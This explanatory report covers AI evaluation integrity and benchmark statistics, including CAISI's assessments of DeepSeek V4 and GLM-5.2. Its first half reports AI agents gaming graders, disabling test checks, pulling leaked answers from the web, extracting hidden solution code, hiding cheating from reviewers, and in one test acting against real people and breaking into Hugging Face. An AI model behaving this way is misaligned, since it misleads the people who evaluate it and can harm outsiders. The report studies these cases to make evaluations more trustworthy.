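| Cybench | Found the secret string or a walkthrough online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read a later version of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks to pass the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Produced the required effect without using the specified vulnerability | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

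CVE-Bench gives an agent a publicly known software vulnerability, which the agent must use to cause a particular effect on a test server, such as making the server stop responding. The scoring program checked only for the effect, and models from both OpenAI and Anthropic found other ways to cause it. Some of the 15 tasks had loopholes that several models found. CAISI's version includes private tasks, but an agent can still find loopholes in the test environment of a private task.

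The percentages are shares of all runs, including failed ones, so the shares of successful runs would be higher. For SWE-bench Verified, they can be checked against CAISI's counts. Five models each attempted 498 tasks once, for a total of 2,490 runs. o3 read later code in two successful runs (0.08%), and o4-mini passed five tasks by grader gaming (0.2%). These averages hide large differences between models. The five tasks add one percentage point to o4-mini's score, enough to reverse the order of two closely matched models, while the other four models gained nothing from grader gaming.

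CAISI presents the shares as lower bounds because its reviewers may have missed cases. Checking by hand removes false alarms but cannot add cases that no reviewer flagged. The reviewers worked mainly from lists of known tricks, with a general category for anything else, so they were probably worst at recognising new tricks.

### What stronger models may change

All 14 models in CAISI's Cybench transcripts tried at least once to guess the secret string without solving the puzzle, and no guess was correct. Only o3 and GPT-5, which were among the newest and most capable models in the review, succeeded by finding answers online, and GPT-5 did so more often. More capable models could therefore cheat successfully more often even if they don't try more often.

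The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models try to cheat more often. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built versions of common benchmarks that no honest solution could pass. NIST reports that some leading models cheated on most of these tasks, and that more capable models generally cheated more. However, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports no clear relationship between capability and the rate of attempts in a study of cyber tasks. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the study covered five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of its runs.

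The two studies measured different things. A model can pass an impossible task only by cheating, so the first result partly reflects how good each model is at finding a loophole. UK AISI counted cheating attempts whether or not they worked. Five models are too few to reveal a modest trend. The institute thinks a model's training, including training to follow instructions and rules, matters as well as its raw ability.

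### Search agents that find the benchmark online

Some tests need the internet because they measure how well an agent searches it. Hugging Face, a website for datasets and models, hosts many benchmarks. NIST reports that when Scale AI blocked the site, models' performance fell by about 15% on the benchmarks the company was running.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how this happens on six sets of medical questions. They mainly studied Tongyi DeepResearch because its full search record is visible. The agent comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, where some of the researchers work. They looked for search results pointing to sites that host benchmarks or exam questions, for pages containing the question or its source text, and for pages containing both the question and the answer.

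Only pages with the answer gave a clear and consistent advantage. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, 19% of the agent's provisional answers were right just before it absorbed such a page and 79% just after. The researchers' counts show how often the agent found answers:

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer found online |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24%) |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (8%) |
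| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3%) |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (3%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 149 | 3 (2%) |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (1%) |

The last two benchmarks date from 2025. They leaked least, but they did leak.

The researchers conclude that leaks can inflate scores by up to 4% on the subset of Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the gap between the agent's 24.8% on all 149 questions and its 20.8% on the 77 for which no suspicious site appeared in its search results. It is probably too high, because the agent found the answers to only three questions, which can have added at most two points. The score on the 77 questions also has a standard error of more than four points. MedMCQA provides better evidence because leaks were common there. Leaving out the questions with leaked answers lowers the agent's score from 87% to about 85%.

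Frequent leaks don't necessarily raise scores much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. But it scored 97% with web search off, which left little room for improvement, and 99% with it on.

A search test may also have the opposite problem and reward memory. BrowseComp's questions should require long, persistent searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) gave models four attempts at each question without any tools, and the best model got 44.5% right at least once. The paper then introduced 335 new human-written questions, each depending on a fact published in the 90 days before the new benchmark was built. Without tools, every model scored below 2% on these. With search, models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although human searchers needed about as much effort on both.

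Another advantage of new questions is that at first no website contains them with their answers. But the researchers have posted the set on Hugging Face, where agents may find it, and later models will have trained on the facts. The study also doesn't separate how much scores fell because models couldn't rely on memory from how much they fell because models couldn't find leaked answers.

### Controlling what the agent can reach

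The most direct way to stop agents from finding answers online is to block internet access, but this also blocks legitimate uses. In CAISI's transcripts, agents used the internet mostly to install software packages, and on cyber tasks they also read documentation. A human programmer would do the same, so an offline test may underestimate what a model can do in practice. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the centre now runs its coding tests entirely offline but lets agents in cyber tests install packages and visit a list of approved sites. Testers must install every necessary package before an offline coding test, since a model could otherwise fail a task it was able to solve.

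Limiting an agent to approved sites does not help if the benchmark came from one of them. Valyu, another commercial search agent in the medical study, visited no page with a MedQA question and its answer, perhaps because it searches curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts, it found the answers to 78% of the questions.

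UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gives agents open internet access and disables some safety filters to find out what an attacker could do. The agents that acted against real people and organisations in July 2026 were taking such a test. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's agents coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face over several days the same month. Testers who allow internet access therefore have to protect outsiders as well as keep the score valid.

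Cutting off internet access does not protect against answers inside the test environment, like the one in the Cybench configuration file. Code benchmarks often include the project's version history, which records every change and may extend past the date of the bug. CAISI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had looked at later changes, though never at the fix it was supposed to write. Deleting only the later part of the history keeps the task more realistic than deleting all of it, because programmers use the history to understand why code looks as it does. Removing an answer is safer than hiding it. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer to a task. Encrypting the answer offers little protection if the agent can reach the key.

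### Scoring checks and written rules

Testers can make grader gaming harder by restoring the original test files before scoring, which SWE-bench Verified already does. CAISI saw several models edit those files to no effect. Testers can also add checks that the agent cannot see. If the visible tests try a function with the inputs 3 and 10, the hidden ones might try 7 and 250, and a program that only stored the answers for 3 and 10 would fail. Someone has to write these checks for every task, and checks that require more than the task description does will reject correct solutions, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed.

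Some loopholes are easier to close with a sentence in the prompt. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench told the agent to use only the information, files and machines it had been given, and warned that it would fail if it looked up attack code or further details of the vulnerability. These instructions were too strict, because CAISI considered it reasonable for an agent to download the target software's source code, as a human researcher would. They also did not say that the agent had to use the vulnerability in question.

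The new version has two rules. The first lets the agent download and inspect the source code but forbids it to look up exploit code or analyses of the vulnerability. The second requires the agent to use the specified vulnerability, and causing the effect in any other way counts as a failure. The new wording also reduced false alarms in transcript review because the reviewers had a clearer standard.

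Models can break a written rule, and if nobody enforces it, the models that obey are at a disadvantage. CAISI therefore advises testers to state only the rules they intend to enforce. Staff can find and discard the affected runs if violations are rare. If violations are common, a second scoring program can mark those runs as failures.

### Reading the transcripts

Enforcement depends on detecting violations, and asking the model is a poor way to do that. In UK AISI's study, models didn't reliably admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often left the attempts out of their written reasoning too, so a reviewer has to look at what the model did.

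One quick check is to compare the text an agent retrieved with the answer. *Agent2World* (2025), which describes a system that includes a web-searching agent, looked for any run of ten tokens that appeared in both and found none on three benchmarks. Like an n-gram search of training data, this check misses answers that are worded differently.

Language-model reviewers can recognise more, but people need to check their work. CAISI began with reviewers that flagged too much, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but won't see a case that nobody flagged. If reviewers flagged all seven cases of successful cheating in the 2,490 SWE-bench Verified runs and wrongly flagged 2% of the rest, staff would have to read about 57 transcripts instead of 2,490. Staff who read only a small random sample would probably miss all seven cases.

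The reviewers became much more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solutions. To make this possible, a benchmark's developers would have to share the solutions in a form that software can read, and copies could end up in training data or within reach of an agent. CAISI therefore suggests sharing them only on request. Transcripts of private tests also contain the test questions, so CAISI suggests publishing a representative sample.

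UK AISI reviews the transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated the results. It acknowledges that the review slows its evaluations and that pressure to report quickly could leave too little time for it. According to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the two institutes and other evaluators have jointly described how to build and validate review tools, with examples in Inspect Scout, an open-source program from UK AISI and Meridian Labs.

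### How to score a run in which the model cheated

Once testers have found the cheating, they have to decide how to count it. METR faced this decision with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It measures a model's 50% time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines as the estimated time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Its estimate depended heavily on how it treated those attempts:

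| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 60 honestly, fails 30 and passes 10 by cheating. Counting the ten as failures gives 60%, which is too low if the model could have solved some of them honestly. Counting them as successes gives 70%, which is right only if it could have solved them all. Discarding them gives 60 out of 90, or 67%, which is fair if the ten tasks were of average difficulty, but a model may well cheat more often on tasks it cannot solve.

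The three results in this example are within ten points of one another, whereas METR's estimates differ by a factor of more than 20. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take people 16 hours or more, so how METR treats a few attempts can change its estimate a lot. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

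The choice also affects how GPT-5.6 Sol ranks against Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, whose time horizon METR had estimated to be at least 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks below it if cheating counts as failure and far above it if cheating counts as success.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the strongest existing models and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on the developer's own figures, which an outside test is supposed to check. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have produced different estimates.

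A better option, when affordable, is to remove the leak and rerun the affected tasks. Anthropic did this after improved checks flagged 11 BrowseComp questions that a group of Claude Opus 4.6 agents had solved in unintended ways. It updated its list of blocked sites and reran the questions, and the agents still answered eight correctly. The score fell 0.24 points, from 86.81% to 86.57%. Counting all 11 as failures would have lowered the score by almost 0.9 points and penalised the model for eight questions it could answer without the leak.

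## Calculating scores and uncertainty, with two US government reports as examples

Chance still affects a model's score after an evaluator has removed leaked answers and rerun the affected items. A model that solves 91% of one set of questions might solve 89% or 93% of another set of the same kind. In 2026 CAISI published two reports that estimate this uncertainty and also combine many scores into one figure per model. The May report covers DeepSeek V4 Pro (V4) and the July report covers GLM-5.2, both open-weight models from Chinese companies. Most of the debate over the reports is about the combined figure.

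### The standard error of a percentage

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the model 91.4 ± 2.0 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. That score means 181 right answers. If *p* is the share of right answers and *n* the number of items, then

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.914 × 0.086 / 198) ≈ 0.020,

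or 2.0 percentage points, as CAISI reported. If someone could test the model on many different sets of 198 such questions, its scores would typically land about two points from their long-run average. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 87.5% to 95.3%.

Readers have to check what an error bar represents. The bars on the July report's benchmark charts show one standard error. Those in NIST's assessment of Kimi K3, published later that month, show 95% intervals, which are about twice as long as one-standard-error bars would be for the same data. When two one-standard-error bars just touch, the gap between the scores is only about 1.4 times its own standard error, so chance could easily explain it.

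The formula fails when a model gets everything right. CAISI's table gives GPT-5.5 a score of 100.0 ± 0.0 on OTIS-AIME 2025, which has 30 school mathematics problems. The calculated uncertainty is zero because 1 − *p* is zero, but GPT-5.5 could still miss the next problem. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. One alternative is the Wilson interval, which runs from about 89% to 100% for 30 right answers out of 30.

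GLM-5.2's 98.6 ± 0.8 on the same 30 problems has a different flaw. The result is consistent with seven attempts at each problem, 207 right answers out of 210, and a formula that treats all 210 attempts as separate items. But seven attempts at one problem provide less information than single attempts at seven problems. If all three mistakes were on one problem, averaging each problem's attempts first would give a standard error of 1.4 points instead of 0.8. Items that share a reading passage or source cause the same trouble. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that standard errors that account for such clusters could be more than three times the usual ones.

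Comparing two models on the same questions can be more precise than their separate error bars suggest. GPT-5.5 scored 95.5 ± 1.5 on GPQA-Diamond and answered eight more questions correctly than GLM-5.2. If the results were independent, the standard error of the four-point gap would be √(2.0² + 1.5²) = 2.5 points, and the gap could be chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the paired formula, which uses the difference on each question. If GPT-5.5 was right on ten questions that GLM-5.2 missed, and GLM-5.2 was right on two that GPT-5.5 missed, the standard error falls to 1.7 points and the gap is probably real. If those counts were 16 and 8, the standard error would stay at about 2.5 points. CAISI's table has only totals, so readers cannot tell which case applies.

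### Accuracy on these items and on the wider set

In February 2026, NIST addressed the problem of repeated attempts in a technical report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report distinguishes two things a score might estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the items in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all items of that kind, including ones nobody has written.

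An invented example shows why they should have different error bars. Suppose a model always solves 150 of 198 items and solves each of the other 48 half the time, so its average score is about 88%.

| Attempts per item | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 points | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 0.6 points | 1.6 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.5 points |

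More attempts remove the luck involved in answering the 48 uncertain items, so they can determine the benchmark accuracy completely. To learn how the model would do on items outside the benchmark, the evaluator needs more items. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a study of coding tests, makes the related point that pooling all the attempts as if they were separate items gives an interval that is not a valid estimate of either kind of accuracy.

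In this example, the usual formula applied to one attempt per item gives 2.3 points, which is right for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark but not on the wider set of questions.

Keller and colleagues also propose calculating generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, a method long used in other fields. In this method, the chance of a right answer depends on the language model's ability and the item's difficulty, and the difficulties are assumed to follow a bell curve. The program estimates the curve's width from the data, then averages the success rate over the whole curve.

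They tested the method on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite). Its estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages, with narrower intervals that depend on the extra assumptions being roughly right. For example, if a benchmark mixes very easy items with nearly impossible ones, a bell curve describes their difficulty badly and the interval may be too narrow.

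The method also estimates how hard each item is. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, sorting the test by those labels would not reliably separate easy questions from hard ones.

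In BIG-Bench Hard, a group of the models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid, but their results varied in different ways. On the table problems, they answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On the logic problems, the same model was more likely to get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Repeating the same questions would therefore add more information about performance on the logic problems, while adding new questions would add more information about performance on the table problems.

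Neither error bar allows for leakage, and memorised answers would, if anything, make the standard error smaller.

### Putting 35 models on one scale

CAISI wanted a single figure for each model's overall capability. It had results for 35 models on 16 benchmarks, and V4 had taken nine of them, so a plain average would have compared models that sat different tests. It used a method based on item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams, to estimate the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. The probability that a model solves a task is

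*p* = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves the task half the time. If its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, it succeeds 73% of the time, and if two units higher, 88%. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. Taking only hard tests does not lower a model's estimated ability, because the fit accounts for the tasks' difficulty.

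CAISI then converts abilities into points, on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. An extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave V4 800 ± 28 points and GPT-5.5 1,260 ± 28, with 95% intervals. The gap is 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds are

10^(460/400) ≈ 14 times as high.

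If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve it 14/15 of the time, or about 93%. If V4 solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61% of the time, and if V4 solves it 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99% of the time. If the two errors are independent, the gap is 460 ± 40 points, so the odds ratio is between about 11 and 18.

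No single benchmark in CAISI's table has an odds ratio that large. The largest is about 5, on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking puzzles where GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 scored 32%. This is consistent with the statistical model, whose ratio applies to each task separately. Suppose a benchmark has 60 easy tasks that V4 solves 97% of the time and 40 hard ones that it solves 10% of the time. V4 scores 62%, and a model with 14 times the odds on every task scores 84%. The odds ratio between those two scores is only about 3, because both models solve nearly all the easy tasks.

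### What the one-number model assumes

CAISI's version of IRT assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally well. A task with an ambiguous description probably does not, since a strong model may fail it as often as a weak one. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested this assumption on eight safety benchmarks and rejected it on all of them. Within each benchmark, some items separated models about ten times as sharply as others. The study preferred a model that gives each item its own sharpness as well as its own difficulty.

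With the richer model, CAISI's estimates of each task's sharpness would be noisy, because it had only 35 models and many more tasks, while school exams have thousands of test-takers. The safety study had to add statistical constraints to keep its own estimates stable. CAISI says it chose the simpler version for its simplicity and strong predictive performance, though neither report gives figures for that performance.

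The assumption of a single ability may matter more. CAISI treats skill at hacking, programming, science, abstract puzzles and mathematics as one quantity. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) found evidence of two distinct abilities within planning tasks alone. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recommends IRT for understanding benchmarks but warns that IRT also assumes items are independent once ability is known, an assumption that some AI benchmarks may violate.

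If models differ in their mix of skills, their overall scores depend on how much each skill counts. CAISI weighted its five fields equally, and the benchmarks equally within each field. In the V4 table, the only abstract reasoning benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, therefore counts as much as the three mathematics benchmarks combined. This weighting is reasonable because it keeps a field from dominating just by having more tests, but other weights would also be reasonable and would give V4 a different score.

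### From points to "about 8 months"

CAISI plotted each model's points against its release date and found that V4 performed similarly to OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, more than eight months before V4. It also fitted a straight line through each country's frontier models (those more capable than any earlier model from that country) and concluded that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months.

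GPT-5.5 came out in the same week as V4. If GPT-5 scores about 800 points, the American frontier gained about 460 points in eight and a half months, or roughly 54 a month. At that pace, V4's margin of error of 28 points equals about half a month of progress. The margin accounts for chance variation in the results, taking the benchmarks and the IRT model as given, but not for any error from the choice of benchmarks.

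The choice of benchmarks made a large difference. Florian Brand and Nathan Lambert, who write a newsletter on open models, identified three results that drive the gap. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, named CTF-Archive-Diamond, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language. Simple averages of the scores in CAISI's table bear them out:

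| Benchmarks | V4 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, FrontierScience, GPQA-Diamond and three mathematics tests | 88% | 87% | 92% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 | 41% | 56% | 76% |

On the six benchmarks in the first row, V4 matches Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months earlier, in February 2026. V4 is far behind on the other three, which carry half of CAISI's total weight across the nine benchmarks V4 was tested on.

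The first row is also weak evidence that V4 is close to the frontier. All three models scored at least 90% on each of the four tests of mathematics and GPQA-Diamond, so those tests are close to saturation.

### What PortBench reveals about contamination

In DeepSeek's own report, which used benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 appeared about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's estimate was lower, which could mean that V4 had trained on the public tests. CAISI described PortBench and the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 as held-out and uncontaminated, so a model that did well on public programming tasks but badly on PortBench might have memorised the public ones.

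The scores of all four models in the table make this hard to conclude:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (unpublished) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% | 3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% | 32 |

GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model, has almost the same public score as V4, and its score drops just as much on PortBench. If PortBench is simply harder, weaker models should lose more points on it, and the four models' drops fit that pattern. V4 might still have been trained on SWE-bench Verified tasks, since OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had been exposed to some of them, but a 30-point drop doesn't prove it.

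The two tests differ in length as well as secrecy. Rewriting a whole program takes many more steps than repairing one bug, so V4 may be worse at long tasks, whatever it was trained on. Its weak result on CTF-Archive-Diamond also suggests that secrecy isn't the only explanation, because CAISI's July report lists that benchmark as public. Leaked answers could only have raised V4's score, which was still 32%, the same as GPT-5.4 mini's.

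Any leak of PortBench itself would favour the American models. CAISI ran V4 on servers it rented, so DeepSeek never received the tasks. But CAISI queried the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, which took the tasks out of its control, although there is no evidence that anyone trained on them.

### GLM-5.2 and its error bars

The July report on GLM-5.2 adds standard errors, which allow a closer check. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. These are CAISI's results on the same two benchmarks, with the standard error of each fall calculated from the two separate errors:

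| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 9.5 ± 2.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 3.0 ± 3.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 26.4 ± 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 29.8 ± 6.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 33.6 ± 4.9 |

GLM-5.2 falls 7.2 points further than Opus 4.8, but the standard error of that difference is about 6.5 points, so chance could easily account for it. Opus 4.8 starts from a much higher score and still loses 26 points. An evaluator who took GLM-5.2's fall as proof of contamination would have to conclude the same about Opus 4.8.

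The error bars support CAISI's narrower claim that GLM-5.2 is weaker at this kind of programming than Z.ai suggested. GLM-5.2 scored 19 points below Opus 4.8 on PortBench, a gap of about three standard errors. The gap between GLM-5.2 and V4 on PortBench is only two points, with a standard error of seven, which is too small to rank them.

CAISI does not state how many tasks PortBench has, but the reported errors imply an upper limit. Partial scores between 0% and 100% cannot vary more than all-or-nothing scores with the same average, so if CAISI treated the tasks as independent, GLM-5.2's error of 4.5 points means that it was tested on at most about 120 tasks. Several tasks may involve the same program in different languages, in which case the true uncertainty would be larger than reported.

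CAISI used 489 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the standard formula reproduces the published error for every model in the table except V4. V4's published error of 2.8 would fit about 250 tasks. CAISI may have run V4 on only part of the benchmark, but it doesn't mention this in the report.

Test conditions can change scores by more than the standard error. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplies, and found that scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. GLM-5.2's standard errors on those tests are between 0.8 and 1.4 points. An evaluator who had never tried the prompt would have published scores several standard errors below the model's best performance.

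CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's overall capabilities resemble those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, six months before GLM-5.2. In hacking, GLM-5.2 resembled Opus 4.6, a lag of a little over four months. V4's lag was eight months, but CAISI calculated it from a different set of benchmarks. The 15 benchmarks used in July did not include ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's weakest results in May. CAISI did not report how much of the difference in lag came from the new model and how much from the change in benchmarks.

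### Objections to the eight-month lag

The length of the lag has political consequences. According to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer.

Nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench. In May the centre promised a detailed description of the benchmark and a fuller account of its IRT method, but its July report still described PortBench in two sentences. Secrecy protects the test from contamination, but it also hides faulty items, as the errors in FrontierMath showed. CAISI could let a few outside experts inspect the tasks, or publish some that it no longer uses.

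Brand and Lambert also point out that CAISI ran V4 on only some of the hacking puzzles, one of the benchmarks that drive the gap, and used IRT to estimate the rest. That estimate depends on V4's ability on other tasks, so the 32% contains less independent information than it appears to. CAISI disclosed the estimation in a footnote but gave the figure no error bar.

They also note that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the official leaderboard. This matters less, because CAISI applied the same rule to every model. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by people who run a private coding benchmark, put the official scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 about six points above CAISI's, so the rule lowered the American scores too.

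A more basic complaint is that CAISI gave all the agents the same plain scaffold. Brand and Lambert would rather test each model with the software it was trained to use and its own prompts. They are right that a plain scaffold may understate what every model can do, but it could make the gap between open and closed models look either larger or smaller. Brand thinks the true gap is smaller than Lambert does.

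### Narrower gaps on other indexes

Epoch AI, which also uses IRT to combine benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index, has found shorter average lags. It estimates that the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind closed ones since January 2026, and that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of four to 14. These estimates compare different groups of models over different periods, and CAISI's eight months is not far above either average.

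Converting points into months is also less exact than it looks. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, has 151.6 points on Epoch's index. That is between GPT-5, which is eight months older and has 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which is five months older and has 153.5. Kimi K2.6's 90% or 95% interval, whichever Epoch uses, runs from 148.4 to 159.3 and includes both scores, so a difference too small to measure can change the estimated lag by three months.

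*How far behind are open models?* explains much of the disagreement by separating public benchmarks from private ones. The analysis covers 17 benchmarks and about 110 comparisons. For each benchmark, it sets score levels, usually five points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model to reach each level and the first open one. Open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones.

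Developers of open models may have trained on the public tests or tuned to them, which would make the private figure the better one. But the analysis lists reasons the private figure may be too high. Some evaluators run open models through outside hosting companies, which can serve a model badly. OpenAI had access to most of FrontierMath, and the companies behind closed models receive ARC's semi-private puzzles directly. Closed models also tend to take more of the tests, so one of them is more likely to reach a given level early by luck. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running V4 itself, but the exposure of ARC's puzzles still applies to its results.

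Sources also disagree about whether the gap is growing. CAISI's chart showed the American lead widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* countered that the index of the company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady gap, and suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. The 17-benchmark study, an independent analysis, also found that the gap had grown since January 2025, on both its public and its private tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks the gap moves in cycles rather than in one continuous trend, with each cycle starting when a leading laboratory turns a new line of research into a much better model. If so, extending a straight line through a few years of releases would predict the next year poorly.

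The most recent public rankings show a much smaller lead. 박 (2026) reported in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came within three points of the top American model on Artificial Analysis's index in October 2026. Earlier that month, 阮 (2026) relayed in *美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence that the American lead had shrunk to 3%. A percentage lead depends on where the scale puts its zero. GPT-5.5 leads Kimi K2.6 by 4% on Epoch's index and V4 by 58% on CAISI's. Neither figure measures the lead in months, and no unpublished test has yet confirmed the October rankings.

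### How CAISI compared costs

CAISI also reported that V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, a comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. GPT-5.4 mini was the only model left after CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. CAISI gave it 749 ± 46 points and V4 800 ± 28, a gap that chance could explain.

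This comparison matches models fairly on ability, but it doesn't show how much someone now paying for GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.6 would save by accepting a weaker model. The filter also relied on public benchmarks, which CAISI suggests overstate V4's ability. It could therefore have excluded a cheap American model that scored lower than V4 on public benchmarks but did as well on unpublished tasks.

Which model is cheaper depends on how many tokens it reads and writes, and on how much of the input the provider has already stored. V4 cost $1.74 per million tokens of new input and $3.48 per million of output, against $0.75 and $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini. If both models read 1,000 new tokens and write 10,000, V4 is about 20% cheaper. If they read 100,000 new tokens and write 10,000, V4 costs about 74% more. V4's price for stored input is much lower than GPT-5.4 mini's, which helps V4 on long agent tasks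 that reread the same files.

CAISI compared costs only on tasks that both models solved. That makes the tasks comparable, but a buyer also pays for failed attempts, so a model that fails slowly may cost more overall than its cost on solved tasks would indicate. The comparison also left out PortBench, because CAISI's method could not yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2, because of a technical fault in GPT-5.4 mini's run.

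### How far CAISI's precautions go

CAISI says that it committed to its benchmark suite before seeing the results, which would rule out picking tests because V4 did badly on them. Outsiders have to take its word for this, but publishing a dated list of benchmarks before the next evaluation would let them verify that commitment. Even with a suite fixed in advance, CAISI may have known from testing earlier Chinese models where such models tend to be weak.

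To rule out a faulty installation, CAISI used the settings that DeepSeek recommended and reproduced the company's own result on GPQA-Diamond. For GLM-5.2 it reproduced two results, on GPQA-Diamond and the AIME 2026 mathematics exam, partly because it ran a compressed version of the model. These checks would catch a badly damaged model but could miss a small loss of quality, because the standard error on GPQA-Diamond was two points.

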